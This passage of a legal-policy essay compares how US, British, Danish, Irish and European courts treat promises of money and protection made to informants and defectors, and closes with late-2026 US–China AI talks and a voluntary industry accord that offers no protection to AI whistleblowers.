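An agency's reputation for keeping its promises probably protects defectors best through case officers, who know what they promised and have to make similar promises again. The witness who told the Helms Panel about a lifelong commitment seems to have dealt directly with the Does, but the panel still recommended no more than a year of benefits.

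## American informants who can sue

American drug agents, customs officers and FBI agents also recruit people who risk being killed, and they make many of the same promises as the CIA. The Totten bar does not cover police work, so their informants can usually sue over a broken promise, but they often lose.

### Why an agent's word is rarely enough

Informants seldom have a signed contract like the roofer's. They usually claim an implied-in-fact contract, which is a real agreement that a court infers from how the two sides behaved. Williams (2009), in *SGS-92-X003 v. USA*, a ruling of the Court of Federal Claims, listed what such a claimant has to prove:

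1. Both sides intended to make a contract.
2. Each side gave something in exchange.
3. The offer and the acceptance were clear.
4. The official had actual authority to bind the government.

An informant who has spent months among traffickers can easily show that she gave something in return for a promise. It is much harder to show that the agent had authority to make the promise. Hardly any agent has an express power to make contracts, so informants argue that the power is implied, because recruiting and running informants is a large part of an agent's job and can't be done without it. But the Court of Federal Claims (1997) approved an earlier ruling that drug agents could keep in contact with informants and control them without any power to make contracts, and it took the same view of FBI agents.

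Rebecca Salles lost her case in the Federal Circuit, *Salles v. United States* (1998). She said officials had promised her a percentage of whatever the government seized with her help. The court ruled against her, with one judge dissenting, because none of the employees she had dealt with had implied authority to make such a promise. The court added that the forfeiture statute under which many informants are rewarded did not authorize anyone to promise a percentage of all seizures.

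The rule protects public money, but it puts the risk on the informant, who is least able to judge it. Informants meet the agent, not the agent's superiors, and may be dropped if they ask to see the rules on delegated authority. An agency could remove the risk by having someone with authority sign each agreement, but it has little reason to do so while courts reject agreements without that signature.

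A written agreement may not be enough either. In *Yifrach v. USA* (2019), an informant told the Court of Federal Claims that he had a written agreement with the FBI and that his information had led to dozens of convictions. The government denied that the agreement existed and added that, if it did, its signers lacked authority. The court granted the government's motion.

An informant can also argue that an official with authority later ratified, or approved, the promise. Headquarters often approves individual payments to informants, but approving one payment does not by itself ratify everything the field agent promised.

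### The Princess

The case in which Judge Mary Ellen Coster Williams listed those requirements is the most useful comparison with the Does, because the informant lost her claim over money but won her claim over safety. She appears in court papers under her code number, SGS-92-X003, or as "the Princess". Her former husband, a senior Colombian trafficker who was in prison, had told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that she could confirm what he had done.

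Two members of a DEA task force visited her at home in December 1991. She was not under investigation. According to her DEA file, she wanted to get out of the drug business and to make money. The agents tested her by asking for about five kilograms of cocaine. She refused, and they nearly gave up on her before she explained that traffickers would be insulted by such a small order. Her first operation brought in 397 kilograms.

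For almost four years she posed as a money launderer. Her work led to the seizure of about $23 million and to cases against some 80 traffickers and couriers.

#### The commission

She sued in 1997 for nearly $34 million, most of it in commissions. She said that Joseph Salvemini, the head of the DEA's Fort Lauderdale office, had promised her 25 percent of every seizure up to $250,000 each. Salvemini agreed that he had promised a percentage.

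After a trial in 2007, Williams found that Salvemini could pay an informant up to $25,000 a quarter without approval from Washington. The DEA's manual also barred its offices from promising anyone an award. The Princess testified that she knew about the $25,000 limit and had sometimes waited for Washington to approve her payments. Williams therefore decided that Salvemini had promised only to recommend commissions of "up to" 25 percent, and that he had kept that promise. She called it a "trust us" type of agreement.

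The Princess lost because she understood the limits of his power. If she had not understood them, she would probably have lost as Salles did, because he did not have the power to promise more.

She did better when she bargained while still working. In 1992 she told Salvemini she would stop unless she got $10,000 a month. He doubted his superiors would agree, but two days later he called to say they had. The DEA paid her about $1.85 million in all, including expenses and a large award after her release.

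#### The kidnapping

At their first meeting Salvemini promised to do everything he could to keep her safe, and for some time the DEA took care of her. It moved her brother and his family from Colombia to the United States. When a jailed money broker tried to have her kidnapped and killed in early 1995, an undercover agent accepted the contract, and the DEA moved her to another home. She asked the agents to implant a tracking device in her arm, but they told her they had everything under control.

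Her cover was weakening by then. Traffickers blamed her for money they had lost, including about $700,000 that a DEA agent had stolen during one of her operations. In March 1995 a federal prosecutor in Chicago told a defendant that she was an informant. In July the DEA's Rome office intercepted a conversation suggesting that other traffickers knew, although the office later said that her cover might be intact.

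Salvemini sent her to Colombia twice that August. The DEA normally got clearance from its Bogotá office before an informant travelled there, but he did not ask for it. On 31 August a former police major, who provided her security in Colombia and also worked for traffickers, got out of their taxi. Two armed men then stopped it and kidnapped her.

Her captors kept her for three and a half months in a small room with a dirt floor. For the first five days she had a noose round her neck, tied to her hands so that it tightened if she moved them away from her body. She ate the pages of her address book over three days so that they could not use it. They told her that they had killed her mother and daughter. She got out on 15 December, after another DEA source had paid a $350,000 ransom with his own money.

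The DEA then approved an award of nearly $1 million. One of its offices had recommended a set of payments to her partly because they could help with "any future litigation problem".

#### Whether the DEA owed her protection

The government accepted that the court could hear the Princess's claim for commissions but objected to her claim about safety. It argued that the safety claim was really for negligence, and the Tucker Act does not cover torts (civil wrongs other than breach of contract). Williams answered that a claim for breach of contract is still a contract claim even when the government broke the contract through carelessness.

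The government also relied on *Kania v. United States* (1981). A prosecutor had allegedly promised not to charge a man who testified, and then charged him. The man sued for his defence costs. The Court of Claims refused to hear the case because Congress had consented mainly to suits over ordinary dealings, when the sovereign "steps off the throne" to buy and sell. The judges thought the government could make an enforceable contract to protect a witness, but they would look for an official with specific authority to commit the government to pay, and for terms that set out how to calculate what it owed.

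Williams distinguished *Kania* because the Princess had sold her services for money, and her contract was not part of a criminal case that another court could supervise. Williams wrote that if the Court of Federal Claims could not hear the Princess's claim, the breach would be "actionable nowhere". The Supreme Court had accepted that result for the Does four years earlier.

Williams ruled in 2009 that the DEA had ignored its own travel procedures and so broken the duty of good faith that is part of every contract. Her ruling cited a decision in favour of a man who had bought a forfeited car from the Customs Service and spent nearly a year in a Mexican prison because marijuana was still hidden in it. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in 2010 because he had bought the car "as is". The government then argued that an agency does not break a contract merely by breaking its own rules.

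In *SGS-92-X003 v. USA* (Williams 2014), the judge kept the result but gave a stronger reason for it. She traced the DEA's duty to protect the Princess to a promise that Salvemini made at the outset and the agency acted on for years. She also found that sending the Princess to Colombia at all was a worse breach than the missing clearance, because the DEA knew about the death threat, the murder plot, the missing money and the Princess's doubtful cover.

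Salvemini's authority, which had been so important to the commission, mattered less here, perhaps because so much of the evidence came from higher levels of the DEA. Two former heads of the agency testified, and the agency itself had moved her family and provided bodyguards.

The reasoning helps informants whose handlers have looked after them, but it also gives agencies an easy defence. The car buyer lost because his contract disclaimed any warranty. If an informant signs a form on the first day saying that the agency does not promise to protect her, a court would find it much harder to infer a promise from the agency's later kindness.

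#### What the breach was worth

The government argued the missing clearance made no difference, because the head of the Bogotá office testified that he would probably have granted it. But he admitted that he would have refused if he had known of the assassination plot or the prosecutor's disclosure. Williams concluded that with proper clearance the Princess would not have been in Colombia on 31 August.

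Within two weeks of the Princess's release, a neurologist diagnosed her with multiple sclerosis. She had to prove that the breach caused the illness, that this kind of harm was foreseeable when she made the contract, and that her damages could be calculated with reasonable certainty. Causation was difficult to prove because she had had a spinal lesion in 1993, and one of her own doctors said it was very hard to know whether she would have developed the disease anyway. The government called no medical expert. Williams asked only whether the kidnapping was a "substantial factor" in the illness, which is easier to prove than that the illness would not have happened without it.

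She had asked for $10 million. Williams awarded $1,145,161.47, the estimated cost of her care from 2010 for the remaining 25.6 years of her life expectancy, or about $45,000 a year. Almost $1 million was for medication and supplies. She received nothing for pain or distress, because contract law seldom compensates for them and she had not proved an amount. She also received no interest, because neither her contract nor a statute provided for it. If she had come home in good health, the same approach would have given her very little for the three and a half months she spent in that room.

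The Washington Times (2014) reported in December that the Justice Department was appealing, so the award does not settle what the government owes an informant. Even without an appeal, one judge's decision does not bind the other judges of that court.

#### Secrets in an open court

The litigation had taken 17 years by the time of the award, partly because the government kept finding documents. It produced some on the sixth day of the 2007 trial. A secretary then discovered the minutes of two meetings in a disused drawer of classified files, and in 2010 a worldwide search turned up about 15,000 pages. The government also revealed that in 1998, after the Princess sued, it had destroyed evidence, including tapes of her calls with traffickers. Williams called the failure to produce documents "egregious". The parties settled the question of sanctions.

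An informant who can sue still depends on the records kept by the agency she is suing, as the Does depended on the CIA's, but she can complain to a judge who has the power to order a search. In the DEA case, officials had to explain themselves under oath, and the agency's internal memorandums became the informant's best evidence.

The courts protected secrets with fairly simple measures. The Princess sued under her code number. Williams issued both main opinions under seal, gave the parties one to three weeks to propose redactions, and then published them with a few words removed. In the Salles case, the Federal Circuit heard argument in private. These measures fall short of the "absolute protection" that Rehnquist wanted for spies, and the published account of the Princess's travels would identify her to anyone who had met her in Cali. But the traffickers knew who she was by then, and the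 opinions seem to reveal no secret important enough to justify leaving her without a remedy.

### Rewards that Congress promises

Congress can avoid the problem of authority by making the promise itself in a statute. In *Doe v. U.S.*, an informant who had worked with the Customs Service lost his contract claim. He had no evidence that the customs agent or the prosecutor he dealt with had authority to promise an award, so on appeal he relied on the customs statute that provides for rewards.

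Such statutes do not help everyone. In *Lewis v. U.S.*, a man claimed $20 million, arguing that he had made a contract with the government when he offered, under the customs reward law, to gather information about arms imports from Vietnam. The appeals court agreed with the trial court that the law does not create an enforceable contract with everyone who agrees to supply information. In *Cornejo-Ortega v. United States* (Allegra 2004), the judge also found for the government, against a prisoner who claimed $2.2 million for information about one of its ten most wanted fugitives, a man accused of murdering a DEA agent.

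Whether an informant can sue for a reward depends largely on the wording of the statute. The Attorney General pays awards from forfeited property "at the discretion" of the office, which gives an informant little basis to sue. Two newer schemes, for tax and securities, make the reward more like a debt the government owes.

Congress rewrote the reward scheme for tax informants in 2006. If someone's information leads the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to collect money in a case where more than $2 million is in dispute, the IRS must normally pay that person between 15 and 30 percent of what it collects. An individual taxpayer must also have had an income above $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned. The informant's share is lower if the tip mostly repeated public information.

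An informant who disagrees with the decision has 30 days to appeal to the Tax Court, which mainly hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS. The informant can ask to remain anonymous but has to give the judge specific reasons, such as a risk to their career or personal safety. The judge weighs those reasons against the public's interest in knowing who uses the courts.

The Tax Court cannot order the IRS to investigate a tip. A federal appeals court held in 2022, in *Li v. Commissioner*, that the Tax Court also cannot hear an appeal from an informant whose tip the IRS rejected without starting a case. Informants therefore have a right to a share of any proceeds, but they cannot force the IRS to pursue them.

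Under the securities scheme, which dates from 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must pay an eligible informant 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in a case where those penalties exceed $1 million. The money comes from a fund that Congress set up for these payments. Informants can report anonymously through a lawyer and need not give the SEC their names until it is time to pay them. The SEC must also keep confidential any information that could reasonably identify them, though it can share that information with other authorities in some cases.

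An informant can appeal a refusal to pay to a federal appeals court, but cannot challenge the amount if the SEC has stayed within the range. If the SEC collects $50 million, for example, it owes the informant between $5 million and $15 million. It could choose $5 million, and no judge could consider whether $12 million would have been fairer. Charles de Arnaud had much the same problem in 1862, except that he was not guaranteed a minimum.

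These are the strongest financial rights that American law gives informants. They work because the government receives money and can share it with the informant, so nobody has to decide what a warning was worth. Information about a secret weapons programme brings in no money, so a scheme that covered it would need another way to set the payment. Neither statute offers a new identity or a safe place to live. Beyond confidentiality, the statutes mainly protect informants from employers who punish staff for reporting.

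### Witness protection

The federal witness protection programme, which offers a new identity and a safe place to live, is the closest public equivalent of what the CIA promises defectors. A detailed statute governs the programme, and Section 3521 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2023) lets the Attorney General relocate witnesses, and their families if they are also in danger.

The arrangement looks contractual. Before protection starts, the Attorney General must, where practicable, sign a memorandum of understanding with the witness. It sets out the protection the government will provide, and the witness agrees to testify, commit no crimes and meet other conditions. The programme must also have a procedure for complaints, with a chance for someone not involved in the case to resolve them. The Attorney General can end protection if the witness substantially breaches the memorandum, but must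 first give notice and reasons. The Does asked the CIA for much of this but did not get it.

Under the statute, the United States and its employees "shall not be subject to any civil liability" for deciding whether to provide protection, and a decision to end protection "shall not be subject to judicial review".

Judges have applied these words as written. In *United States v. Gigante*, Casso, an organized-crime witness, asked to return to the programme after the government removed him for crimes he admitted. The trial judge told him to finish the internal appeal first, but the appeals court held that the judge had no power to consider the request. In *Golder v. Holder* (2013), a U.S. District Court cited both clauses when it dismissed another claim.

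A protected witness thus has a written promise from an official who clearly had the authority to make it, and still cannot enforce the most important part. Secrecy is a weak explanation, because the programme's existence is public and the government often names its witnesses in open court. Congress seems to have worried more that witnesses would use lawsuits to argue with the marshals who run the programme, or that judges would send dangerous people back to unsuspecting towns. Casso's case makes that worry look reasonable, but the same clause applies to a witness who did nothing wrong and was removed by mistake.

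The liability clause refers to decisions about whether to provide protection, so it may not cover marshals who agree to protect someone and then do it carelessly. A witness who sued over this would still have to overcome other rules that shield officials' judgement calls.

The witness protection programme also doesn't cover everyone. The DEA's manual allowed the agency to pay to move an informant who could not enter the programme, but a local chief could authorise only $5,000 of security spending without headquarters' approval.

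### Visas for Afghans and Iraqis who worked for the United States

Congress made a more public promise to people who had worked for American forces and diplomats in Iraq and Afghanistan. In laws of 2007 and 2009, it created special immigrant visas for those who faced serious threats because of that work. Like PL-110 status, these visas lead to permanent residence, but most recipients were not spies, and they applied through the State Department.

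Many applicants waited for years, so Congress added a timetable. According to Katsas (2024), a federal appeals judge, the government "shall" become more efficient so that it "should" process applications within nine months, except in cases with unusual security risks. The government argued that it alone controlled the pace and that courts could not enforce the timetable. A judge in Washington rejected both arguments in 2016, in a case brought by nine Iraqis.

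A larger group sued in 2018. According to the State Department's *Afghan SIV References*, the court ruled on 20 September 2019 that the delays were unreasonable under the general statute for challenging federal agencies, read together with the nine-month provisions. The judge used Congress's nine-month figure to decide how long was too long, a milder step than enforcing it as a deadline and granting visas once it had passed.

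In February 2020 a federal judge extended her ruling to all Afghan and Iraqi applicants for Special Immigrant Visas who had waited more than nine months for the government to act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Afghan and Iraqi Allies v. Pompeo et al* (2020) refers to evidence that applicants had been murdered while their cases were pending. *Court Rules for Thousands of Afghan and Iraqi Special Immigrant Visa Applicants* (2020), a statement from IRAP, the refugee-rights group that represented them, said that the government had 30 days to propose a plan for deciding the overdue cases. The court approved a plan that June.

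Ryan Crocker, a former American ambassador to both countries, had told the court that the delays undermined other countries' trust in American commitments. In *Tenet v. Doe*, the government used the same argument about reputation to say that judges should not hear the case.

The applicants could win because a published law set a time limit and their employment was not secret. Thousands of them had the same complaint, so they could share lawyers and did not each need to prove what they had been promised. They won the right to a decision within a reasonable time, but not to a favourable one, and the government kept its power to stop admitting people.

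It used that power in 2025. In late November, after the authorities accused an Afghan man of shooting two National Guard members in Washington, the State Department stopped issuing visas to anyone travelling on an Afghan passport. In December a presidential proclamation ended the exemption of these special visas from an existing ban on Afghan travellers, effective 1 January 2026. Congress's deadline for new Afghan applications passed on 31 December 2025. The lawsuit has continued under several secretaries of state, and the group now lists it as *Afghan and Iraqi Allies v. Rubio*. But a plan for processing applications on time does little for applicants whom the President has barred from entering.

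| Promisor | Legal basis | Forum | Secrecy measures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA or FBI, to an informant | Contract, written or implied, made by an official with actual authority | Court of Federal Claims, then the Federal Circuit | Code names, sealed opinions, redactions, private argument | Money for proven loss; in the Princess's case, nothing for distress and no interest |
| IRS, to a tax informant | Section 7623 of the tax code | Tax Court, if the IRS acted on the tip | Anonymity if the judge agrees | Normally 15 to 30 percent of what the IRS collects |
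| SEC, to a securities informant | Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act | Federal appeals court, but not on an amount within the range | Anonymous reporting through a lawyer; SEC duty of confidentiality | 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected |
| Attorney General, to a protected witness | Section 3521 and a written memorandum | Internal complaints procedure; no court review of termination | New identity | Whatever the internal procedure allows |
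| United States, to Afghans and Iraqis who worked for it | Laws of 2007 and 2009, with a nine-month target | Federal district court | Group lawsuit whose title names no applicant | An order to process applications under a plan, with no right to a visa |

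## Countries that hear secret agents' claims in closed hearings

Martin McGartland said that he spied on the IRA for the police in Northern Ireland from 1987 to 1991, and that British officials later broke their promises to look after him. The English courts let his claim go ahead under rules that allow a judge to hear the secret parts without him. The U.S. Supreme Court had thrown out a very similar claim by the Does after deciding that closed hearings could not protect spies well enough.

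The High Court's *McGartland & Anor v The Attorney General* (2014) gives McGartland's account. After he escaped from IRA kidnappers, he lived in the north-east of England under a new name until somebody tried to kill him in 1999. Officials then promised him money and other help. He said they had not delivered all of it, his health had suffered, and their mistakes in protecting him might have put him in danger. His partner, Joanne Asher, also sued.

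According to The Irish Times' *IRA informer Martin McGartland's MI5 case to be held in secret*, McGartland had already told his story in a memoir, *Fifty Dead Men Walking*, which became a film. The British government still refused to confirm or deny that he had been an agent, as the CIA had done with the Does.

### How a closed hearing works

British courts used to protect secrets mainly through public interest immunity, their version of the state secrets privilege. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled that only Parliament, not judges, could introduce a closed procedure for ordinary damages claims.

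British ministers wanted closed hearings because, they said, they were having to settle claims they might have won when their best evidence was too secret to use. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by Sir Duncan Ouseley, records that the government presented the choice as closed hearings or "no justice at all". Closed hearings can also help claimants, because public interest immunity excludes secret evidence that would have supported their case, but Parliament's main aim was to let the state defend itself.

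Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a case runs roughly like this:

1. **Application.** The government, the other side or the judge can propose the closed procedure. A minister must first have considered claiming public interest immunity instead.
2. **The judge's test.** The judge must be satisfied that the ordinary rules would require someone to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice". A judge can still refuse, but none had used that discretion when Ouseley reviewed the Act.
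3. **The special advocate.** The Attorney General can appoint a security-cleared lawyer to represent the claimant's interests in the closed parts, which the claimant and his own lawyers cannot attend. The claimant is not the special advocate's client in the usual sense.
4. **What the claimant learns.** The government asks permission to withhold its sensitive material. The special advocate can argue that the claimant should have it, or at least a summary, known as a gist. But the court's rules forbid any disclosure that would damage national security, however much the claimant needs it.
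5. **Trial and judgment.** The claimant's own lawyers argue the open part of the case and the special advocate argues the closed part. The judge may then write an open judgment for everyone and a closed one containing the secret reasons.

The judge must also keep reviewing whether the case still needs the procedure. The Act changes only how a court handles evidence and gives nobody a new right to sue. McGartland therefore still had to show that the officials' promises created a legal duty.

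### What the courts decided about McGartland

McGartland's lawyers asked Mr Justice Mitting to make the government answer the claim in full before he considered any closed procedure. They argued that the government could no longer sensibly refuse to say whether McGartland had been an agent. Mitting replied that the closed material was relevant to that question and that he could not fairly decide the question without considering it. He also thought the government would have to explain how it protects people at risk and trains their handlers to answer the complaints about McGartland's safety.

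The lawyers then offered to undergo security vetting, along with Asher. Mitting objected that vetting was intrusive and would take months, and that somebody would still have to decide whether McGartland himself could be trusted. The delay was a weak reason, because the argument about procedure went on for another year. His better reason was that the government wanted to keep its protection methods within the intelligence community, though that would exclude almost any claimant's lawyers, however trustworthy. The CIA had been less strict with the Does' lawyers, giving them security clearances but showing them very little.

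Mitting expected the hardest problem to be McGartland's dispute with his handlers over what had happened between them. Normally both sides would give evidence in front of each other and the judge would decide whom to believe. If the handlers could not appear openly, he wrote, the court would have to decide whether the issue could be "justly determined at all". He postponed that decision until both sides had set out their full cases.

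The Court of Appeal dismissed McGartland's appeal in July 2015. According to New Law Journal's *McGartland and another v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), the court held that Mitting was right to allow the closed procedure before considering the request for a full defence. Lord Justice Richards accepted that much open material supported McGartland's claim to have been an agent, but noted that the government had never officially acknowledged it. As in the American cases, the memoir and the film carried much less weight than official confirmation would have.

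These rulings settled only the procedure. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on use of closed material procedure* (2017) lists the final judgments for the year to June 2017, and McGartland's case is not among them. No judgment on whether officials broke their promises appears to be public. His case is therefore good evidence that a court can accept a claim like the Does', but not that it can decide one.

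### What claimants have won

The British government reported 54 applications to use its closed-hearing procedure in the first five years, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Many came from people who said that British officials had been involved in their detention or torture abroad, or in violence during the Northern Ireland conflict.

Claimants won in court in two of the last 22 cases in Ouseley's schedule. Eric Kind got a judge to quash the National Crime Agency's refusal of a high-level security clearance. Michael Gallagher won a ruling that the government must hold an inquiry into whether it could have prevented the Omagh bombing. Neither claim was for money, and the schedule does not record a judge awarding damages in any of the 22 cases.

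Five more cases settled. It's hard to tell from a settlement whether the claim was good, because a government may also settle a claim that is merely expensive to fight. In one case the judge had refused to allow closed evidence, and in another the parties agreed on liability before using any.

Some claimants asked for closed hearings themselves. Three of the 13 applications in the year to June 2017 came from people suing the authorities in Northern Ireland, two of them on behalf of men who had died. A claimant who suspects that the secret files support his case may prefer a judge who reads them to a trial that looks fairer but in which nobody does. A defector whose written agreement is in the agency's files could well make the same choice.

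### How fair is it?

Whether a closed hearing helps an agent depends largely on what would happen to the claim without one. The Does got no hearing, so a closed one would have helped them. McGartland may have been worse off with a closed hearing, because under the old rules the government might have had to settle if it could not use its secret evidence against him.

Mr Justice Irwin defended closed hearings in a claim by two British men who said that British agents had helped to have them detained and tortured in Somalia. He thought that without the secret evidence, one side would very probably win by default. He also rejected a "confidentiality ring", in which the claimants' lawyers would see the secrets but could not discuss them with their clients, because a lawyer might give something away even by a "pregnant silence". If a special advocate saw the secrets instead, the claimants' own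 lawyers would know none of them and could talk freely with their clients.

The special advocate knows the secrets but needs the court's permission to discuss them with the claimant. Suppose a handler says in a closed statement that an agent accepted a final payment at a meeting in March. The agent might be able to prove that he was in hospital all month. But the special advocate cannot mention the meeting to the agent without permission, and the judge must refuse if doing so would damage national security.

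A dispute over a promise suits this procedure better than most disputes, because the agent was present when the officials made the promise. He can tell the special advocate everything he remembers before the advocate sees the closed evidence. His memory doesn't help with what happened inside the agency, such as whether headquarters authorised the promise or why it stopped the payments.

Courts have also been cautious about giving claimants gists, or summaries, of secret evidence. In Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Shah* (2025), a tribunal wanted to give a man alleging sex discrimination a summary of the Home Office's secret defence, but an appeal tribunal overruled it. In WLR Daily's *Kiani v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), the Court of Appeal decided that a person challenging a security vetting decision cannot insist on full fair-trial rights if they would undermine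 the vetting system. Both cases came from employment disputes, so a court might be more generous to an agent whose life was in danger.

Sometimes the closed evidence makes little difference. Solicitors Journal's *High Court grants summary judgement in Hale-Byrne diplomatic cables case* describes a claim over an arrest. The judge found from the open evidence that officials had decided on the arrest before the event that the claimant blamed for it, and the closed evidence reinforced that finding. The claimant could therefore understand why he had lost, though he could not check the closed evidence.

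#### When the secret evidence is wrong

A judge who hears one side's evidence in private relies heavily on that side to tell the truth. That reliance recently failed badly in a case involving MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The case concerned a man known as X, an MI5 agent who had abused a woman known as Beth. She brought a claim against MI5 before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which deals with complaints about the intelligence services. The BBC was also investigating X, and litigation over its programme reached the High Court.

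MI5 gave false evidence in three sets of proceedings, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *Survivor of abuse by MI5 agent wins damages settlement*. On 17 March 2026 its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, apologised for relying on "incorrect evidence" and for poor record keeping (MI5, 2026). MI5 paid the survivor, Beth, a confidential sum without admitting liability. Investigators were still trying to establish how the false evidence reached the courts and whether anyone should face contempt proceedings.

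The special advocates in the X litigation could hardly have been expected to know that MI5's evidence was wrong. Special advocates can question witnesses, but they usually can't compare the answers with a client's memories, as Hale and Alaniz could with the CIA witness's answers.

#### Did secrets get out?

No secret reached the public from the closed hearing itself in any of the British cases described here. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that closed hearings protect secrets, since a foreign intelligence service that learned something would not announce it.

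The X litigation ended a secret when the High Court (2025) confirmed, at the start of its judgment on the false evidence, that X had been an MI5 agent. Supporters of the American rule could fairly say that he would have had more protection if no court had heard the matter. But the BBC had already been preparing a programme about him, and MI5's own conduct had become the issue before the court, so the case is not a typical example of what happens when an agent sues over a promise.

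### Denmark orders an acknowledgement

In 2018 a Spanish court sentenced Ahmed Samsam, a Dane of Syrian origin, to eight years in prison for belonging to Islamic State in Syria. He said he had gone there to report on Danish fighters for Denmark's two intelligence services, the domestic PET and the military FE. He sued both services to make them admit it, which the British government refused to do for McGartland.

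The newspaper Berlingske had backed his story in 2020, but the services would not confirm it. CPH Post's *Crime Round-Up* (2022) reports that a city court referred the case to the High Court because the result could affect the services' future work.

Samsam lost there in November 2023. According to Malay Mail (2023), the judges did not decide whether he was telling the truth, because they thought an acknowledgement would not change his chances of reopening the Spanish case. Justice in Conflict's *Vindicating a “Justice Murder”* (2025) adds that the needs of state security also influenced them. During the trial, newspaper editors testified that representatives of the services had threatened them with jail if they did not reveal their reporters' sources.

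On 2 September 2025 Denmark's Supreme Court reversed that decision and ruled that the two services must acknowledge that Samsam had worked with them on his trips to Syria in 2013 and 2014, and that they had paid him for information about Danish fighters in Syria. The services published an admission within hours, according to The National (2025), and their lawyer called the ruling "regrettable". Samsam did not win damages in this case, but AFP's *Denmark high court rules Dane was spy not jihadist* (2025) reports that the ruling cleared the way for him to seek a reversal of his conviction in Spain.

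This goes further than a closed hearing, because the remedy was to publish the fact that the Totten bar keeps hidden. But the order was narrow, and its operative passage did not name a handler, describe a method or state how much the services had paid.

It's too early to know whether the ruling will make Danish recruits more nervous or more confident. Most of the damage to secrecy came before the ruling, through press reports and, allegedly, leaks by senior officials. Samsam's need was also unusually strong because silence left him with a terrorism conviction, whereas the Does lost money and perhaps safety.

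### Protection as a human right

A private trial can be enough to protect secrets that the claimant already knows. In *Mooney v Commissioner of an Garda Síochána* (2016), David Mooney claimed that the Irish police had made promises to him about witness protection. Mr Justice Gilligan of the High Court of Ireland heard the case in private and then published a judgment. Mooney lost because he had broken the terms he accepted on entering the programme, and because his discussions with the police were too general to prove a specific promise to move him abroad. The Does' claim to "security for life" could also have failed for being too general, but unlike them, Mooney had a judge rule on the facts.

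The European Convention on Human Rights gives claimants a different legal basis, because it protects the right to life whether or not an official promised anything. R.R., a Serbian who had belonged to a drug-trafficking gang, brought such a claim against Hungary. He had given information in return for a plea bargain and had to testify in open court. The authorities put him, his partner and their three children into witness protection, with new identity papers, an allowance and housing. They later expelled the family on the ground that R.R. had stayed in touch with criminals.

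In *R.R. and Others v. Hungary* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had breached the right to life by withdrawing a family's protection without showing that the danger had passed. The children had done nothing wrong, and the gang still had the same reason to attack them. An American judge would have had no power to review the decision to withdraw protection.

A defector who relies on this right does not have to prove what the officer said or that the officer had authority to say it, as he usually would. But he does have to show a real danger, and the right covers only what he needs to stay alive, which may be much less than a house and a pension. It is also slow to enforce. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out the court's judgments, was still dealing with the Hungarian judgment in December 2021 (resolution on *R.R. and Others against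 Hungary*, 2021).

The European Court of Human Rights does not expect states to tolerate everything protected witnesses do. In a later Romanian case, the witnesses broke the rules and refused to cooperate, but the authorities did not expel them and looked for other ways to protect them. The court found no violation.

The same court has limited how far a government can use secrecy to block a claim entirely. In *Tinnelly v. United Kingdom* (1998), a demolition firm in Northern Ireland said it had lost a public contract because of religious discrimination. A minister certified that the decision was made to protect national security, and by law no tribunal could question the certificate. The court held that this violated the firm's right to a hearing, partly because Britain had found ways in other cases to protect secrets while letting a judge examine the facts.

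On that reasoning, a rule like *Totten* would be hard to defend in a country bound by the Convention. But the right to a hearing covers only disputes over rights that national law at least arguably recognises. The firm could point to an anti-discrimination statute. A secret agent would have to argue that an official's private promise of support created a legal right. The British courts do not seem to have ruled publicly on that question in McGartland's case.

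## What treaties, treaty proposals and AI laws offer informants today

No binding treaty yet lets states check each other's AI development, so an AI informant has no treaty body to report to and no treaty promise to rely on. As of late 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI, six American companies have signed a voluntary accord, and a few laws protect staff who report their employers. The only AI texts that would help an informant leave a country are proposals.

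### Diplomacy in late 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

The U.S. and Chinese governments then published separate summaries, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI. Both passages describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither mentions inspections or people who report breaches.

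On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way and the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said he expected them to share good practice on testing models before release.

An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to disclose. A state hiding a prohibited project would not report it, so the other side would have to learn about it from spies, satellites or an insider. Even willing governments may have little to share. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in the two countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires the companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would require it have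 stalled in Congress. Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary, single-page document. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint a common auditor.

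None of the four commitments protects an employee who reveals that the controls have failed. He could tell the internal team or the auditor, but the company has not promised to keep him on afterwards, and he probably could not sue to enforce a voluntary pledge between his employer and the President. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, in The Western Journal, quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified only these four commitments, informants would be no better off.

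Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and given it 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Lee and Hedlin write that the force is developing ways to report AI incidents and security breaches, but that it is not a regulator and others would have to carry out its recommendations.

### What governments have already adopted

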